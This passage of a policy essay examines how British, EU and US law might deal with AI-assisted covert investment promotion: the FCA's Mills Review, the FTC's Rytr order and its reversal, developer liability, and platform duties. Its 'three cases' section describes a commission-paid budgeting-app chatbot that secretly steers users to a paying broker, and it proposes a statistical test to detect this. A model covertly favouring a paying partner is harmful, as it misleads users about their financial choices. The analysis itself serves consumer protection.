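A larger change would be to treat a chatbot that shapes investment decisions as a financial service. The FCA says general-purpose chatbots do not give regulated advice. In Professional Adviser's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* (2026), the solicitor Gareth Fatchett described asking several widely available models for specific financial advice and argued that the FCA's conclusion needed serious scrutiny.

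The law on advice gives him some support. Since 2018, authorised firms have generally given regulated investment advice only when they make a personal recommendation. The older, wider definition still applies to businesses without authorisation, and it covers advice on the merits of buying a particular investment even if the adviser ignores the customer's circumstances. A chatbot that tells a saver to buy a named lithium miner seems to come close to giving such advice. Its operator could reply that it isn't in the business of giving investment advice, or that a general tool's answer is only information.

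The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI might change retail financial services by 2030. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills concluded that the regulatory perimeter was broadly sound, because it depends on what a business does and not on its technology, but identified three pressures on it. General-purpose tools can influence decisions without clearly doing anything regulated. Authorised firms must follow rules that their unregulated rivals can ignore. Commercial arrangements may also make it harder to tell what is regulated, for example referral fees, paid placement and "preferential routing", which means sending customers to favoured firms.

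That last pressure is the most relevant to covert promotion. Mills warned that arrangements of this kind could become established outside the regulatory perimeter before regulators adapted. He had not seen technology companies trying to make financial services a core business, but a chatbot company can earn money from recommending a broker without becoming one.

Mills proposed that the FCA study general-purpose models within three to six months, finishing by 6 January 2027. He did not recommend extending the perimeter straight away, as Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026) stress in *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, a summary by the law firm Skadden. The study would examine how people use these tools for savings, pensions, mortgages and debts, and what harm results. Lawyers would also work out how existing tests apply to a conversation, including the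 line between advice and guidance, the rules on promotions and on arranging investments, and the requirement that an activity be carried on "by way of business".

The FCA could then amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the perimeter, or leave things as they are. It can't move the perimeter alone because the Treasury decides where it lies. Mills suggested that the FCA meanwhile monitor how far people rely on AI, talk to the companies about their business models, and prepare interventions that it could use before requiring full authorisation.

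For the longer term he wanted the government to consider stronger powers. One option was the Designated Activities Regime, under which the Treasury can let the FCA make rules for an activity without requiring everyone who does it to be authorised. He also proposed giving the FCA direct powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which currently lets the Competition and Markets Authority fine companies without going to court first. That Act keeps the ban on disguising paid promotion as editorial content, so these powers may matter more for covert promotion than any change to the definition of advice.

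By October the FCA was incorporating six of Mills's seven recommendations into its existing work, according to EconoTimes, which did not identify the six. Woodroffe's statement makes it unlikely that the FCA will ask the government for a new perimeter soon, whatever a study finds. It could still amend its guidance, which Mills thought could give early clarity without legislation.

Authorised firms have reason to favour a wider perimeter. PIMFA, which represents wealth managers and financial advisers, wants any change to keep a level playing field for regulated firms, according to International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*. Its members would benefit if chatbot providers had to bear the same costs as they do. They also have a fair point that many consumers misjudge their legal position. In the survey for the FCA, only 40% correctly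 said that there was no formal way to seek redress after following investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool.

The main objection to putting these duties on developers is that savers could lose a source of financial help. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, while about 26% trust general-purpose AI tools for financial advice. If every answer about a share put a developer at risk of committing the crime of acting without authorisation, its simplest response would be to stop answering. That would mostly affect people who can't afford an adviser. But Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, a behavioural finance company, argues in International Adviser that a plausible-sounding chatbot won't close the advice gap unless it is built around a real understanding of the client.

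Authorisation also wouldn't reveal every sponsor. The operator of a chatbot that repeats the lithium articles after a web search may not know that the marketer exists. A duty to be fair, clear and not misleading would at least give that operator a reason to check its sources, but the marketer's articles would look much like other articles.

A narrower rule could apply only to those who receive payment linked to the investments their chatbot recommends. The Treasury could bring them under the Designated Activities Regime, and the FCA could then require the chatbot to disclose the payment in the same answer. Ordinary questions about shares would stay outside the rule. The rule would be hard to draft because a sponsor could replace a £200 commission with a yearly "partnership" fee of the same total value, and it would have to cover both. It would also miss a deployer who receives no payment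 but owns the shares, unless it covered holdings.

### Making developers answer for their tools

A more demanding view is that a company should be responsible for deception that the tools it sells foreseeably produce. In 2024, the FTC tried to apply this view to Rytr, a small American company that sold subscriptions to an AI writing assistant.

Rytr had a function called "Testimonial & Review" that wrote customer reviews. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* describes the FTC's September 2024 complaint about it. Users could get a genuine-sounding review after typing very little, and some subscribers had generated tens of thousands. The FTC alleged that the function had little or no legitimate use and that its likely only use was to help people post fake reviews. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider*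 notes that Rytr itself had not posted any reviews.

The complaint accused Rytr of supplying the "means and instrumentalities" of deception, under a doctrine that holds suppliers liable for giving others tools to mislead the public. It also alleged that selling the function was unfair. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the benefits.

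Rytr settled without admitting liability. The order, which a majority of commissioners approved on 16 December 2024, banned it from offering any service dedicated to or promoted for generating reviews or testimonials. JD Supra describes the ban as covering any AI product "capable of" generating reviews, which would include almost every language model, but the FTC's own account refers to services built or marketed for the task.

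Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented. Ferguson argued that the majority's theory would also condemn makers of pencils, printers and word processors, since anyone can use them to produce a false advertisement. He warned that treating a model as illegal because someone might use it for fraud would turn honest innovators into lawbreakers.

His side soon controlled the agency. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. On 22 December the FTC set the Rytr order aside, with Rytr's consent. By then Ferguson was chairman, and only one other commissioner, Mark Meador, took part in the decision. Inside Privacy's *FTC sets aside Rytr final order* calls the decision the agency's first action to carry out the plan.

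The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the original complaint did not describe a violation. It accepts that the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine can apply when a supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, sells an inherently deceptive product, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will use the product to break the law. In the FTC's view, the complaint fitted none of these situations. It acknowledged that an honest customer could use Rytr's review-writing function for a first draft, and it never alleged that Rytr knew what subscribers did with their reviews or that anybody had published one.

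The last of these criticisms is serious, because a regulator accusing a company of helping people deceive the public should be able to point to some deception. The comparison with pencils is less convincing, because a pencil doesn't invent a satisfied customer, and by labelling a function for testimonials the company was inviting people to produce them without having used the product. The FTC could have brought a narrower case with evidence of published fake reviews and of subscribers whose use of the service made their purpose obvious.

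Neither decision came from a court, so later commissioners could return to the theory. The 2025 order also leaves developers liable if they have reason to know what a customer is doing. It doesn't settle what happens when a model makes up the false claim itself, for example by writing that three analysts recommend a mining company that no analyst follows. A regulator might say the developer supplied deceptive marketing material, but the developer would reply that its customer chose to publish it.

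The developer's legal responsibility for the lithium articles depends on whether it had "reason to know". A developer that examined the whole account might see 400 articles with invented bylines, all featuring the same company. An honest investor relations firm might also ask for hundreds of articles about one company, but would have less need for invented reporters. However, a standard based on knowledge favors developers who don't look. Anthropic and OpenAI investigate accounts and publish what they find, so they know more and face more legal risk than a rival that checks nothing. The law could require every developer to look, but that would mean examining the private drafts of many honest writers.

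Strict liability, which requires no proof of knowledge, would avoid that problem and insure readers against losses, but it would deter almost no promoters. Suppose that one financial article in 1,000 belongs to a covert promotion, and that the developer must refund the readers' losses. In the lithium case those losses come to £80,000, or £200 for each of the 400 articles. Spreading each £200 over 1,000 articles would add 20p to the price of an article, raising it from about a penny to about 21p. The lithium marketer could easily pay the £84 that 400 articles would then cost. If developers couldn't tell financial articles apart well enough to price them, they would probably refuse many of them instead.

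European law has moved away from this kind of liability for financial losses. In 2025 the European Commission dropped its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a saver who overpaid for shares.

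### Making platforms verify or pay

British banks and payment companies want technology companies to share the cost of online fraud. Since October 2024 they have had to refund most people tricked into sending fraudsters a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim, with the sending and receiving firms each paying half. The social networks where many of these frauds begin pay nothing towards the refunds. The banks argue that a platform will never check advertisers carefully enough if it earns money from fraudulent advertisements and loses nothing when the fraud succeeds.

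Britain relies on fines instead. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks and search engines to reduce the risk of illegal content, and social networks must remove it quickly once they know about it. Priority offences include fraud, breaches of section 21 and dishonestly concealing facts from investors. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Separate duties on fraudulent paid advertising apply only to the largest services, and only after Ofcom has listed those services and written a code of practice.

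Including section 21 matters for covert promotion because a platform can apply it without knowing about the marketer's shares. The platform only has to judge whether a business is using a post to promote an investment and whether an authorised firm approved the promotion. This is still difficult when the post links to what looks like a news article. The Act also excludes content from recognised news publishers, so a promotion published in a real newspaper would largely escape these duties.

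The EU combines disclosure with a limited duty to pay. Its Digital Services Act requires platforms to show on whose behalf an advertisement appears, and who paid for it if that was someone else. In November 2025 negotiators agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that will require very large platforms and search engines to accept financial advertisements only from advertisers who can show that they are authorised or exempt. A platform that ignored a notice about fraudulent content will also have to compensate payment companies that refunded the victims.

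Platforms' best reply is that they would have to pay for wrongdoing they can't recognise. This reply is weak for fake brokers, since checking a regulator's register costs little. It is stronger for the lithium articles, because a platform could verify the marketer's name, address and bank card and still learn nothing about the shareholding.

Liability would change a platform's behaviour only if the platform expected to pay often enough. Suppose one platform received the whole £40,000 distribution budget. Leaving its own costs aside, it would lose money on the marketer only if it expected to refund more than half of the readers' £80,000 loss. Under the EU text, it would have to pay only after ignoring a notice, and readers of an accurate article have no reason to send one. The refunds also mainly cover fraud by people pretending to be the customer's bank. Someone who buys real shares through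 their own broker can't claim a refund in Britain or under the EU's new rules.

Instead of proof of authorisation, platforms could require anyone advertising an article about particular shares to declare whether they, or the person paying them, hold any. The lithium marketer would lie, but the false answer would be recorded with a date and payment card details, and a prosecutor could use it as evidence of dishonesty. Honest newsletters could answer in a few seconds. A demand for proof of authorisation would burden them much more, because many lawful financial writers don't need authorisation and would have to explain why on an automated form.

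### Three cases

The proposals reach different people depending on how the promotion works. The lithium campaign involves a commercial model and a marketer in Britain. In another case, a budgeting app's chatbot steers users to a trading platform that pays the app £200 per new customer. The hardest case is a promoter in a country that won't cooperate, who owns shares listed on a British exchange and runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

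| Who carries the duty | Lithium campaign | Budgeting app paid by commission | Offshore promoter | Cost to lawful writing and answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor and deployer, as now | The marketer, if somebody finds them | The app and the trading platform | The promoter, mostly in theory | Little beyond present rules |
| Operators of chatbots, through a wider perimeter | Only a chatbot that repeats the articles | The app, and general assistants that take similar payments | Only a chatbot that repeats the articles | High if it covers every answer, low if it covers only paid ones |
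| Developers | The developer, if it has reason to know | The developer, although its customer wrote the instruction | Whoever released the model, who can't withdraw it | High, through refusals and inspection of private drafts |
| Platforms | Platforms that carry the posts and advertisements | Usually nobody, unless the app advertises | Platforms that bring in British readers | Moderate, mostly extra checks and mistaken removals |

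Existing law works best against the budgeting app. The app sends the answers in the course of business and gains from each sale, so its chatbot's recommendations are probably promotions that need approval. The trading platform is also responsible for promotions it pays for. The developer may be able to see the app's system prompt, but a broker's own chatbot could lawfully have much the same instruction, so the prompt alone doesn't prove an offence.

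Regulators can also test a chatbot without the companies' cooperation. Suppose five trading platforms suit a beginner equally well, and the same model without the app's system prompt names each about a fifth of the time. If the app's chatbot names its paying partner in 40 of 100 test conversations, that is five standard deviations above the expected 20. This result wouldn't prove payment, but it would justify demanding the app's contract with the partner.

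In the lithium campaign, the marketer is the right target, but is hard to find. The developer could help most by providing evidence. If it kept records of requests for a reasonable period and handed them over under court order, honest users would lose much less than if it judged each article before writing it. A marketer who knew about the records could switch to an open-weight model, though this would be somewhat inconvenient.

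Making the developer of an open-weight model liable would punish it for releasing the model at all, because it can't see or stop any particular use. The burden would fall on everyone who uses these models for ordinary writing, and copies already on people's computers would keep working. Of the four proposals, only duties on platforms are likely to reduce an offshore promoter's audience, because the promoter needs British readers and has to find them through companies that Ofcom can fine.

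None of the four proposals places a duty on the promoter's broker, although the broker sees the sale. Firms that execute trades on British markets must already look for suspicious orders and report them to the FCA under the retained Market Abuse Regulation. A large sale during a burst of online praise is a good candidate for such a report, wherever the client lives. American courts have frozen brokerage accounts at the SEC's request before the agency could name the traders behind them, and English courts can also freeze assets in market abuse cases. Acting in time is difficult because the promoter can withdraw the money within days of selling.
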